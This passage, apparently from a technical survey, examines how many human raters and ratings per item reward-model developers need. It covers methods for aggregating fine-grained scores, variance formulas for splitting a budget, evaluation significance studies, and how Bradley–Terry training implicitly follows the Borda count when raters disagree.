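Kagrecha and colleagues attribute the pattern to the information that averaging discards. To predict the share of people who would give 0 or less, averaging uses the share of raters who did, so it treats a −1 and a −5 the same. This loses nothing on a binary scale, where each rating is already a yes or a no, but on a finer scale each cumulative share ignores some of the detail in the ratings.

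The strength of a harsh rater's marks can help predict what other people think of an item. Suppose half of all items are popular and get a positive mark from 80% of people, while the other half are unpopular and get one from 30%. Ben never gives a positive mark. He gives popular items a mild negative mark (−1 or −2) 80% of the time and a strong one (−3 to −5) 20% of the time, and does the reverse for unpopular items. A developer who knows only that Ben's mark is negative can't tell which kind of item it is, so the best prediction is that 55% of people would give a positive mark. But if his mark is mild, the item is popular with probability 0.8, and the prediction becomes 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. If it is strong, the prediction is 40%. Averaging counts Ben as one vote against the item in both cases.

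Exact scores would help even if nobody were unusually harsh. Suppose opinions on every item follow a bell curve with the same known spread. A developer could estimate the curve's centre from the exact scores, then calculate all the cumulative shares from the curve. Estimating a share p by counting gives a variance of p(1 − p)/K, while calculating it from the curve gives a variance of about φ²/K, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. At the centre these are 0.25/K and 0.16/K, so the curve method needs 36% fewer raters for the same precision. One standard deviation from the centre they are 0.134/K and 0.059/K, so it needs 56% fewer.

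These savings are similar to those in the experiment, including the smaller saving for the share in favour, which depends on a point near the middle of the scale. This may be a coincidence, since real opinions don't follow identical bell curves and regularised averaging does better than plain counting. But the researchers did not test a fitted curve, which requires no second group of raters, so some of the network's advantage could come from smoothing that this much simpler method can also provide.

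Kagrecha and colleagues make two assumptions to extend their claim beyond the Thai data. One is that reducing marks to yes or no loses more information about the population as G grows. This is almost guaranteed when the coarse scale comes from merging points on the fine one. The eleven-point mark then contains all the information in the five-point mark, and both give the same yes or no at a shared threshold, so the loss can't be smaller on the finer scale. This isn't guaranteed when people actually answer on different scales, because they may use a fine one carelessly. The researchers expect the advantage to stop growing at some point, for instance if people with a hundred-point scale answer only in fives and tens.

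The other assumption is that the network extracts all the useful information from the marks. The researchers think this likely given enough data and a large enough network. Theirs had two hidden layers of 25 or 50 units and trained on about 816 items at a time, which isn't much for learning the habits of up to twenty raters. If it missed some useful information, a better network could work with fewer raters, so on this point the experiment may understate how far the number of raters can be reduced.

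Even if both assumptions hold, the argument has a gap. The researchers imagine a restricted network that receives only the yes-or-no version of each mark, and argue that the full network's advantage over it grows with G. Here advantage means the number of raters the other method needs divided by the number the full network needs. Averaging is no better than the restricted network, so the full network's advantage over averaging is at least as large. The researchers conclude that the advantage over averaging must also grow, but its lower limit can rise from 1.2 to 1.5 while the advantage itself falls from 2.0 to 1.6. The evidence that it grows therefore comes only from the experiment. Training the restricted network on the eleven-point data would have shown how much of the 54% comes from exact scores.

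### From a rating scale to two or three classes

Developers of reward models often discard the detail in people's ratings before any averaging. Kagrecha and colleagues reviewed the loss functions in five well-known projects from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All five asked people how much better one answer was than the other, but trained mainly on which answer won.

Suppose five people compare two answers and give marks of 3, 1, 1, −1 and 0, where positive marks favour the first answer. One common loss drops the neutral mark and uses the share of the remaining marks that favour the first answer, which is three out of four, or 0.75. A stricter version also drops weak preferences, which leaves only the 3 and raises the share to 1. Another loss counts a neutral mark as half a vote, which gives 3.5 out of 5, or 0.70. If the two marks of 1 had been 3s, the first and last results would still be 0.75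 and 0.70.

Nobody calculates these averages explicitly, but training on each choice separately has the same effect, as in the earlier example of a three-to-two vote.

Raters for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the developers merged the top two levels and discarded comparisons at the lower two, which they had also paid for.

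Some developers do use the strength of a preference, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of doing so. Meta experimented with a margin for Llama 2, an earlier model, requiring a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was strong. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference. Other developers have used soft labels, which replace the verdict with a probability, such as 0.95 for a strong preference and 0.65 for a very weak one. The table shows the resulting loss when the reward model already scores the preferred answer 0.8 points higher.

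| Loss | Strongest preference | Weakest preference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Margin of 3 or 0 | 2.31 | 0.37 |
| Multiplied by 3 or 1 | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| Soft label of 0.95 or 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

The soft label can make training narrow the gap. With a label of 0.65, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.62, so training would reduce the current gap of 0.8. With the margin or the multiplier, training always pushes the gap wider, and only the strength of the push differs.

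In all three methods, the developer chooses the numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn them from data with an ordinal model. It resembles the earlier model with personal thresholds, but its thresholds apply to the gap between two answers' scores and are the same for everyone. On a seven-level scale, the model predicted the exact level of new comparisons 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time.

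The ordinal method's gains in ranking answers were less consistent. The researchers trained three language models on each of two datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The best version of the ordinal method had the highest average in three of the six cases, and a method with hand-chosen numbers had the highest in the other three. In one case the researchers also trained a plain Bradley–Terry model, which made 433 errors, compared with 282 for the ordinal model. Keeping the strength of preferences can therefore help a reward model considerably. But this comparison used one combined label per item, so it doesn't show how many raters a developer should hire.

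### When the saving covers the cost of training

The network needs fewer raters per item, but training it requires a second set of ratings. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 items and a five-point scale. Averaging over twenty raters per item takes 200,000 ratings. With the 29% saving, the network needs about fourteen raters per item, or 140,000 ratings. Training it on 1,000 of the items takes another 20,000 ratings from twenty more people. The total is 160,000 ratings, a saving of 20%.

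The result depends on the number of items, because the training cost is fixed.

| Items (N) | Ratings with averaging | Ratings with the network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 34,000 | 70% more |
| 3,333 | 66,660 | 66,662 | None |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 | 20% fewer |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,420,000 | 29% fewer |

Developers who collect only a few ratings per item would have to process more items before the network reduced the total number of ratings they need. If averaging over five raters is good enough and the 29% saving still applies, the network saves about 1.5 ratings per item, so it would take roughly 14,000 items to make up for the ratings used to train it.

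The example also assumes that the same fourteen people rate all 10,000 items. The Thai raters had about a week for 1,020, so 10,000 would take about ten weeks at that pace. A developer who needed the ratings sooner would divide the items among several groups, but a network trained on one group's ratings would not have learned the habits of the others. If each group needs its own 20,000 training ratings, two groups reduce the saving to 10% and three eliminate it.

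Kagrecha and colleagues instead suggest two ways to adapt the network to missing ratings, neither of which they tested. If only a few ratings are missing, an extra input marking which ones may be enough. If most are missing, as in ordinary feedback datasets, the network may also need the text of the item and information about each rater.

An item's text can only partly substitute for raters. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tried to predict from an item's features how widely its ratings would vary. The predictions correlated moderately with the actual variance. The models did worst on items that produced opposing views, and often underestimated how opposed those views were. These are the items for which a developer most needs the whole distribution of ratings.

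Researchers can also learn from raters' habits without a second group. In *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Via Self-Supervised Learning*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict each person's mark from everyone else's marks on the same item. The method gives more weight to people whose marks are easy to predict, because skilled raters tend to be predictable. But it gives them less weight if their marks mostly follow those of particular other raters, because such marks add little new information.

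Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are equally accurate, but Ana's and Ben's errors correlate at 0.8 and Chloe's are independent. The best weights are about 26% each for Ana and Ben and 47% for Chloe. Compared with a plain average, these weights lower the variance of the estimate from 0.51 to 0.47 times that of a single rater. The gain can be much larger with many raters. In the researchers' simulation, about twenty people with ideal weights matched a plain average of a hundred. It took about seventy people when the weights reflected each person's accuracy but ignored the correlations.

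To compute the ideal weights, the developer must know exactly how everyone's errors are related. The learned weights performed nearly as well only when there were many items, although they beat averaging throughout. The method estimates the population mean rather than the whole distribution, and the researchers tested it only on simulated raters. Like the network, it works best when the same people rate many items.

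### Whether finer scales save raters

A developer can't choose a scale by comparing the 54% saving in raters on eleven points with the 44% saving on five. Each figure compares two methods on the same scale, and predicting by averaging is harder on the eleven-point scale, which has ten cumulative shares to predict instead of four. The network's percentage saving could be larger on eleven points even if it took as many raters as on five, or more. Kagrecha and colleagues say that five-point scales may still be better in some settings because they are simpler and more common.

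The results for the share in favour can be compared more directly, because this quantity is much the same on every scale. Averaging eleven-point marks to estimate it uses little more than which side of neutral each mark is on, so it should need about as many raters as averaging yes-or-no answers. A network trained on yes-or-no answers needs about 6% fewer raters than averaging, and one trained on eleven-point marks needs 36% fewer. A finer scale therefore greatly reduces the number of raters needed to estimate this share only when the developer also changes how they combine the marks.

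That comparison leaves out the training cost and assumes that people would answer a yes-or-no question according to which side of the midpoint they marked on the eleven-point scale. It also comes from survey questions in one country, and there seems to be no published replication. The researchers also assumed that combined ratings of equal quality would produce equally good reward models, which is plausible, but they didn't train any to test it.

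Liu and colleagues trained reward models on labels of different granularity, keeping the number of labels the same. They treated a strong existing reward model as the truth and used it to simulate labels with two, three or five levels. Most of the gain in accuracy came from adding a third level, a tie option. In the smaller of their two models, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with two levels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. In the larger, it rose from 82.4% with two levels to 85.8% with three and stayed there with five.

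In their theory, one fine label can replace several coarse ones because it can have lower variance. Suppose 80% of the population prefers answer A. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. With a tie option worth 0.5, the label could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06. One of these labels is therefore as informative as about 2.7 binary ones.

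This works only if raters' labels average to the population's preference on every scale. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer, which asks them to estimate other people's opinions. Raters who report their own preferences may give quite different labels. If 80% of people strongly prefer A and 20% strongly prefer B, nobody uses the middle of the scale, and the finer labels are no more precise than binary ones. If everyone slightly but consistently prefers A, the average label is 0.75, although 100% of the population prefers A.

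Finer feedback can also cost more to collect or be harder for a model to use. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) studied text-to-image models using both real and simulated preferences. Fine-grained feedback helped in controlled settings where the researchers knew which attributes mattered, but in some other settings it produced worse models than coarser feedback did for the same budget.

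## Many ratings of few items, or few ratings of many

The main objection to collecting many ratings per item is that the developer gives up a lot of variety. Forty ratings of one chatbot answer cost about as much as one rating each of forty answers, and a reward model can learn from all forty answers.

The objection is strong because a model can pool ratings of similar items. Suppose a developer wants to know how much people like a certain kind of answer, such as sympathetic replies to nervous users. The population's mean ratings of such answers have a variance of 0.2, and individual ratings of any one answer have a variance of 1.65, as in earlier examples. Forty ratings of a single answer estimate the average for all such answers with a standard error of 0.49 points, which is large because that answer may be unusually good or bad. One rating each of forty answers gives a standard error of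 0.22, although the developer then knows very little about any particular answer.

### The error of an average over many items

The same reasoning gives a formula for any split of the budget. Item variance is the variance in the items' population means, rater variance is the variance in people's leniency, and residual variance covers people's own views and momentary errors. Suppose the developer draws N items and M people at random, gets K ratings of each item, and gives each person the same number of items. The average of all the ratings then has three independent sources of error.

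The N items may happen to be better or worse than items in general. Averaging over N of them reduces this error's variance to the item variance divided by N, and rating the same items again does nothing to reduce it further. Each person supplies a share 1/M of the ratings, so each person's leniency adds the rater variance divided by M², and all M people together add the rater variance divided by M. The residual errors differ from rating to rating, so their contribution shrinks with the total number of ratings, N × K. The sum is

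variance of the average = item variance / N + rater variance / M + residual variance / (N × K).

With a fixed budget and a fixed pool of people, the split between items and ratings per item affects only the item term. That term is smallest when N is as large as possible, which means collecting one rating per item.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 ratings, with an item variance of 0.5, a rater variance of 0.25 and a residual variance of 1.4. The last two add up to the 1.65 used above.

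| Ratings per item (K) | Items (N) | Standard error of the overall average, 100 people | Standard error of the overall average, 1,000 people | Standard error of one item's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.052 | 0.021 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.030 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 250 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.087 | 0.073 | 0.13 |

Collecting one rating per item gives the most accurate overall average but too little data to describe any single item. With 100 people, though, the number of ratings per item matters less than one might expect, because most of the error comes from differences in how lenient the raters are. A developer with 100 people and 40 ratings per item would gain slightly more from hiring 900 more people than from spreading the ratings over 10,000 items.

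The formula treats new items as free, but someone has to write the prompts and generate the answers. If preparing an item costs c times as much as one rating, the K that gives the smallest error for the money is

√(c × residual variance / item variance).

With the variances above, the best number of ratings per item (K) is about 2 when an item costs as much as a rating, and about 5 when an item costs ten times as much. Forty ratings per item would be the best way to estimate an average only if an item cost as much as 570 ratings.

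### The case for labelling each item once

Machine-learning researchers studied this trade-off before chatbots became common, mostly with items that have a correct answer. The 2021 paper *Clean or Annotate*, for example, compared labelling 12,000 items once with labelling 4,000 items three times. The usual argument for labelling an item more than once was that a majority vote corrects careless workers' mistakes.

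Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, showed that a model can do much of this correction itself. Their method trains a classifier on the raw labels, then compares each worker's labels with the classifier's predictions, since a careful worker should match them more often than someone who guesses. It uses these comparisons to estimate each worker's accuracy, then retrains the classifier with more weight on labels from reliable workers. Two rounds were enough in the experiments. No item needs a second label, as long as each worker labels many items.

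The researchers also derived an upper limit on the classifier's error. For two equally common classes and equally accurate workers, it is proportional to

√K / (1 − 2b),

where b is the average probability that the method still assigns to the wrong class after seeing an item's K labels. More labels per item reduce b, but they also leave fewer items, which is why √K appears on top. If workers are right 90% of the time, this quantity is 1.56 with one label per item and 1.93 with three, so single labels are better. If they are right 70% of the time, it is 6.25 with one label and 4.67 with three. The limit favours single labels once workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

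In experiments, one label per item was best even with much worse workers. In one simulation with ten classes, a fifth of the workers were always right and the rest guessed, so the average label was right only 28% of the time. One label per item was also best on real annotations of everyday photographs, with a budget of 35,000 annotations. But in the simulation, a standard method that estimated workers' accuracy from their agreement with each other, without using the classifier, did better with up to five labels per item.

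These results depend on conditions that preference data often don't meet. Khetan and colleagues assume that every item has a true label, that unlabelled items cost almost nothing, and that the developer knows who gave each label. On matters of taste, a person with minority preferences would disagree with the classifier as often as a careless worker does, so the method would give that person's ratings less weight.

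*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about testing models. It proves that when labels are noisy, the best way to find the better of two binary classifiers is to spend the budget on one label each for more items. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a set of items, and classifier A is right on 55% of them. If each label is correct 70% of the time, a single label matches A's answer with probability 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.52. A majority vote of three labels is correct 78.4% of the time, which raises this probability to 0.528. A developer with a budget of 3,000 labels would pick the wrong classifier about 1.4% of the time by labelling 3,000 items once each, and about 3.6% of the time by labelling 1,000 items three times each.

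The vote does worse because it makes the average lead at most 1.5 times as large, while tripling the number of items divides the random error by √3, or about 1.73. This result also applies to items with a correct answer. It assumes that labels are independent and equally accurate, and that new items cost nothing extra.

Repeated labels are more useful when the training method makes good use of them. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) predicts that a model trained on every individual label will usually beat one trained on majority votes. It also predicts that the majority-vote model's probabilities will become less accurate as the number of labels per item grows, because the votes hide how often people disagreed. In tests on finding objects in images, *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found that repeated labels were justified only with training methods designed for several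 annotators. With those methods, it judged the loss from having fewer images to be negligible. *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (2023) shows mathematically that repetition can reduce the part of a model's error that comes from noisy labels, but notes that this gain has to be weighed against the benefit of labelling more items.

### Ranking systems by their average score

Developers often want to know which of two systems gives better answers on average. If the same person rates both systems' answers to a prompt, that person's leniency cancels out of the difference, as does the difficulty of the prompt. The remaining error has two parts:

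variance of the average difference = D / N + R / (N × K).

Here D is the variance across prompts in one system's true advantage, and R is the residual variance of a single person's difference. The total N × K is fixed, so one rating per item is again best unless the advantage is the same on every prompt. In that case, the split makes no difference.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested this with machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents from English into German and Chinese. The translations came from fifteen sources for German and thirteen for Chinese, including a human translator for each language. Three raters assessed every translation, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

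The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They called a ranking stable if every statistically significant difference between two systems in one simulated study had the same direction in another. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each of half as many documents. In this setting, differences between documents caused more error than differences between raters.

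The ratings also show that averages over many documents can be reliable even when individual ratings are not. Two raters' rankings of the German systems had an average correlation of 0.40 when based on a single document, and 0.69 when based on all the documents both raters had assessed. For the Chinese systems, the correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.85.

Giving all translations of a document to the same rater, rather than assigning them at random, roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings. This required no extra ratings, and part of the gain came from raters' leniency cancelling out, as described above.

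Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit untrained raters or other tasks. They could only compare one rating per item with two, and they tested only whether rankings were stable. They note that Graham and colleagues (2015) needed at least fifteen ratings per passage from crowd workers to score individual passages reliably.

### When an evaluation needs many ratings per item

Some evaluations measure how closely a model's predictions match people's ratings of each item. The target for each item is its average rating, so errors in those averages affect the result.

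Suppose model A predicts the population mean of every item exactly, and model B's predictions are always 0.3 points too high. A developer compares the models by their mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a model's prediction and the item's average rating. Ratings are roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1.28 points, and errors are independent. With one rating per item, even model A appears to miss by about a point, because a single rating is typically that far from the population mean. The table shows how well 10,000 ratings separate the two models.

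| Ratings per item (K) | Items (N) | Expected gap between the models' errors (points) | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.20 | 13.6 |

A larger K helps here because errors above and below the mean don't cancel when the score uses absolute distances. If the developer squared the distances instead, the last column would be 11.7 for every K. The best split can therefore depend on the score's formula as well as on the data.

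Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this with simulations based on existing datasets. They fitted curves to the ratings in each dataset and used them to simulate human ratings and the responses of two models. Model A's responses came from the same distribution as the human ratings, and Model B's came from a slightly altered one, so a good evaluation should find that A is better. For each N and K, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. They counted a difference as significant when the p-value was below 0.05.

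Five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common measures. Even with 1,000 items, it took at least 25 ratings per item to get a significant result with mean absolute error. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting more per item, up to 100, gave lower p-values with this measure and with one that compared whole distributions of responses. A third measure, "Wins", which is the share of items on which A comes closer to the human average, worked better with more items and fewer ratings of each. Homan and colleagues explain that small changes in an item's average often leave the winner of that item unchanged, so measuring the average more precisely helps less.

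These results don't carry over directly to every evaluation. Each model gave K simulated responses per item, so a larger K reduced the noise in the models' responses as well as in the human ratings. A developer whose model gives a single fixed score would see only part of that gain. Many of the datasets had too few ratings per item to show how opinion on one item was distributed, so the researchers had to assume a distribution. The simulation also treated every rating as coming from a different person, which ignores that some raters are consistently more lenient than others.

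Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed the last of these assumptions. They resampled real ratings instead of drawing from fitted curves. Their main dataset was DICES, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. In one version of the simulation, they drew raters separately for each item. In another, they drew one set of raters and used their ratings of every item, so a harsh rater affected the whole evaluation.

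For each measure, the researchers looked for the smallest budget that gave a significant result, then for the number of ratings per item (K) with the lowest p-value at that budget. For mean absolute error on DICES, the smallest budget was 1,000 ratings, both when they drew raters separately for each item and when the same people rated every item. The best split was 25 items with 40 ratings each in the first case and 10 items with 100 ratings each in the second. The best K also rose from 40 to 100 for a measure of the distance between distributions.

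When the same people rate every item, K equals M, so the only way to add people is to raise K. The shift may therefore come from averaging over more people's leniency rather than from collecting more ratings per item. A developer could also average over more people by giving different people different items. The largest K tested was 100, and when the models differed less, the best K moved only from 80 to 100.

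Other measures and datasets gave different answers. Accuracy, which compares majority labels, needed 5,000 ratings on DICES, and its best K was 40 in both versions. On a large dataset of toxic comments, the best K for accuracy was 1. For mean absolute error on the same comments, the best K rose from 9 to 20 when the simulation kept batches of comments with the people who had rated them. Only five people had rated each comment, so a simulated K of 20 had to reuse the same few ratings. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the DICES raters, the results were similar to those for the comments. Some of the K values may therefore be low because the original researchers asked so few people.

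"Wins" also favoured 100 ratings per item on DICES, contrary to the earlier simulations. A developer can't safely choose K just by knowing which measure they will use, and would do better to run a similar simulation on a small pilot dataset.

### A case where three ratings are enough

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTRA-TEST* that small panels are enough to decide whether a language model can replace a human rater. Their test repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human ratings for each item. It measures agreement across the whole sample before and after replacing one of each item's three ratings with the language model's. The model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% level, a rise in disagreement of more than a tenth.

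In simulations, models more accurate than the human raters passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time. Panels larger than three helped only a little, and the researchers call three the most efficient choice.

The test uses three ratings at a time, but a developer may want to collect more. The basic simulation drew from six human ratings per item, and the results were steadier with more. Three can be enough because the test pools agreement over all the items, so it doesn't need a precise estimate for any one of them.

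The test also measures only what raters have in common. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views, a language model that followed the larger group usually passed, even though it misrepresented the smaller one. If misrepresenting the smaller group matters, they suggest running the test separately in each group. This takes at least three ratings per item from every group, or twelve per item for four groups.

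### Why the number of people matters separately

Part of the error in an average can be reduced only by adding more people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proved a similar result for reward models that adapt to individual users. They studied how far a model's average loss on the collected ratings can be from its average loss over the whole population. A large gap means a model can fit its raters well and still predict other people's preferences badly.

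In their analysis, M people drawn at random from the population each compare n pairs of answers, so the budget is M × n. Let W be the variance of the loss within one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and let B be the variance between people in their average loss. The researchers cap the loss and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. For a given model, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

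gap ≤ [g + √(g² + 18gM(W/n + B))] / (3M), where g = ln(2/δ).

As each person rates more items, W/n shrinks towards zero but B stays the same. When M is large, the limit on the gap therefore has a floor of roughly √(2gB/M). Only adding people can lower this floor, and the limit falls towards zero at a rate of about 1/√M as M grows.

The table shows the limit for 10,000 comparisons at 95% confidence, with invented values of 0.04 for W and 0.01 for B.

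| People (M) | Comparisons per person (n) | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 20 people, the limit would still be 0.148 even if each made a million comparisons. These are upper limits, so the actual gap could be much smaller. They assume the model was chosen in advance. A second result, for a model chosen because it fits the data, has the same form but adds a penalty for the number of models the developer could have chosen.

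The result favours many people who each do a little work, but it doesn't support having many raters per item, because K does not appear in the formula. Ten thousand people could each rate a different item, or they could share 250 items with forty ratings each. The proof doesn't cover the shared design, because it assumes new items for each comparison.

This conflicts with the neural network that Kagrecha and colleagues used, which works best when the same people rate every item. Having their 39 Thai raters rate more items would help the network learn those raters' habits, but would provide little more evidence of how well they represent anyone else.

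Learning about individuals also takes more than one comparison per person, even though the limit is lowest at n = 1. Barreto and colleagues built a model that learns features shared by everyone and separate weights for each person, so one person might give long answers a positive weight and another a negative one. For a new person, the model keeps the features and learns only the weights, which it could do well from about 30 comparisons.

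The researchers tested this mainly with simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length. Predictions for new people improved as the training data included more people. With ten comparisons from a new person, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that person's choices. Two large language models that saw the same ten examples did no better than chance. Real people's tastes are less tidy, so the figures are better evidence of how the method works than of how many comparisons a real user would need to make.

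### Choosing a split for each purpose

The studies disagree less than their advice suggests, because they measure different things. One rating per item is best for estimating averages over many items, but several ratings per item are necessary when the result depends on measuring each item accurately.

Comparing subgroups can take many ratings per item or only one, depending on the question. To find out whether older people give higher marks in general, a developer needs many older and younger people, but one rating per item is enough if the items are assigned at random. With a rater variance of 0.25, differences in leniency alone give the difference between groups of 25 and 75 people a standard error of 0.12 points, however many items they rate. With groups of 250 and 750, it falls to 0.04. Finding out which items divide the groups takes many more ratings. An 80% chance of detecting a half-point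 difference on one item requires about 100 ratings of it from each group.

| Purpose | Ratings per item (K) | What to spend the rest on | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to predict an average score | 1, or a few if items are expensive | More items and more people | The variance formula; Khetan and colleagues for items with a correct answer |
| Comparing two systems by their average score | 1 | More items, with the same person rating both systems on each | Riley and colleagues |
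| Comparing two systems by how closely they match people's ratings | From 1 to 100, depending on the measure and data | A pilot study to find the best K | Homan and colleagues; Pandita and colleagues |
| Describing one item's distribution | About 40 for a rough picture, more for a precise one | Nothing, as other items add little without a model | The precision of a sample from the population |
| Comparing subgroups over many items | 1 | More people in the smallest group | The variance formula |
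| Comparing subgroups on one item | About 100 per group to detect half a point | Fewer, carefully chosen items | The precision of a difference between two means |
| Modelling individuals | 1 is enough in theory | More people, with perhaps 30 comparisons from each person whose tastes matter | Barreto and colleagues |

The first row applies to a model that predicts one average score for each answer. A model that predicts the spread of opinions on an item also needs to learn about disagreement, and with only one rating per item, it has to infer that from similar items.

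A developer with several of these aims can divide the budget. Of 10,000 ratings, 4,000 could go to 100 items, with forty ratings each, and the other 6,000 to new items, with one rating each. With 100 people, the single ratings alone would estimate the overall average with a standard error of 0.053 points, compared with 0.052 if all 10,000 were single ratings. The developer could use the 100 heavily rated items to measure how much people disagree, test any model that predicts that disagreement, and estimate the variances needed to plan the next round.

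## What a reward model learns from raters who disagree

Some ratings will contradict one another however a developer divides the rating budget. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so training has to combine the conflicting ratings. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the rule by which it combines them.

"Hidden context" is anything that affects a rater's judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to advise American students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. Because the reward model doesn't receive information about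 income, it gives answers about the grant a low score, and the chatbot mentions the grant less often to the students who need it.

### Why preference learning follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks chatbot answers by the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others. This average corresponds to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it.

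Training minimizes the reward model's loss, which is lowest when each answer's predicted win rates against all the other answers add up to the same total as its actual win rates. Raising an answer's score raises all its predicted win rates, so an answer with a higher actual total needs a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a model that can give any answer any score.

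The researchers also give an example with three answers. Each person has a utility for each answer, a number for how much they value it.

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. The average win rates are therefore 60% for A, 65% for B and 25% for C. The reward model ranks B first, although A beats both alternatives and has more than twice B's average utility. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares puts B's score 0.15 above A's, so the model predicts that 46% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do.

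If the dataset did not contain C, A would come first, because it would win its only comparison. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included. This can happen even when each prompt has only two answers, as in many datasets. A model that scored each prompt separately would then follow the majority, but a real network scores similar answers to different prompts in similar ways, so in effect it compares each kind of answer with many others.

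Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. The people who love A also prefer B to C. If more than a sixth of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 60% and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard training does rank answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. The example breaks this condition because opinions of A vary widely, while everyone agrees about C.

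The Borda count reflects where each person ranks an answer, but not how strongly they feel about it. This works against the low-income students, for whom the grant matters a great deal. But it can also be a safeguard, because a system that gave full weight to the strongest feelings could serve a small group with extreme views.

### What binary choices cannot settle

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by one point of utility, and 40% prefer B by four points. On average, B is ahead by one point. If instead the 60% prefer A by four points and the 40% prefer B by one, A is ahead by two points. If people always choose the answer they prefer, both populations split 60/40 in favor of A, so even a developer with a million raters could not tell which population had produced the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that no method can always rank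 answers by average utility from binary choices alone.

How consistently raters choose an answer partly reveals how strongly they prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a one-point preference chooses their preferred answer 73% of the time, and a rater with a four-point preference chooses it 98% of the time. In the first population, only 45% of choices would then go to A, so the majority of choices would correctly favour B.

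Once people are nearly certain, though, their choices no longer show how strongly they feel. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) consider a population in which 70% slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the 70% prefer A by one point and the 30% prefer B by four, A gets 51.7% of the choices, although B is ahead by 0.5 points on average. If the 30% instead prefer B by a hundred points, B's average lead grows to 29.3 points, but A still gets 51.2% of the choices.

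Aouad and colleagues cite a general result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) that no method can recover a population's average utility from comparisons without assumptions about how people's utilities vary. The best known worst-case guarantee is an average utility within a constant factor of the best achievable.

Aouad and colleagues' method assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The majority then prefers whichever answer in a pair has the higher average utility. Ordinary training can still get the order wrong, because it gives more weight to undecided people. In a simplified case, Aouad and colleagues show that ordinary training learns an average of people's preferences, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices. The variance is about 0.20 for someone who chooses A 73% of the time (0.73 × 0.27), and about 0.02 for someone who chooses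 A 98% of the time.

The sign estimator instead chooses the scores that agree with the most recorded choices. It considers only which answer scores higher, not by how much. In the three-answer example, the order A, B, C agrees with more choices than any other, so the method ranks the answers correctly. If the majorities formed a cycle, no order could agree with all of them. Like ordinary training, the method fails on the 70/30 population, because the minority's strong preferences make the distribution lopsided.

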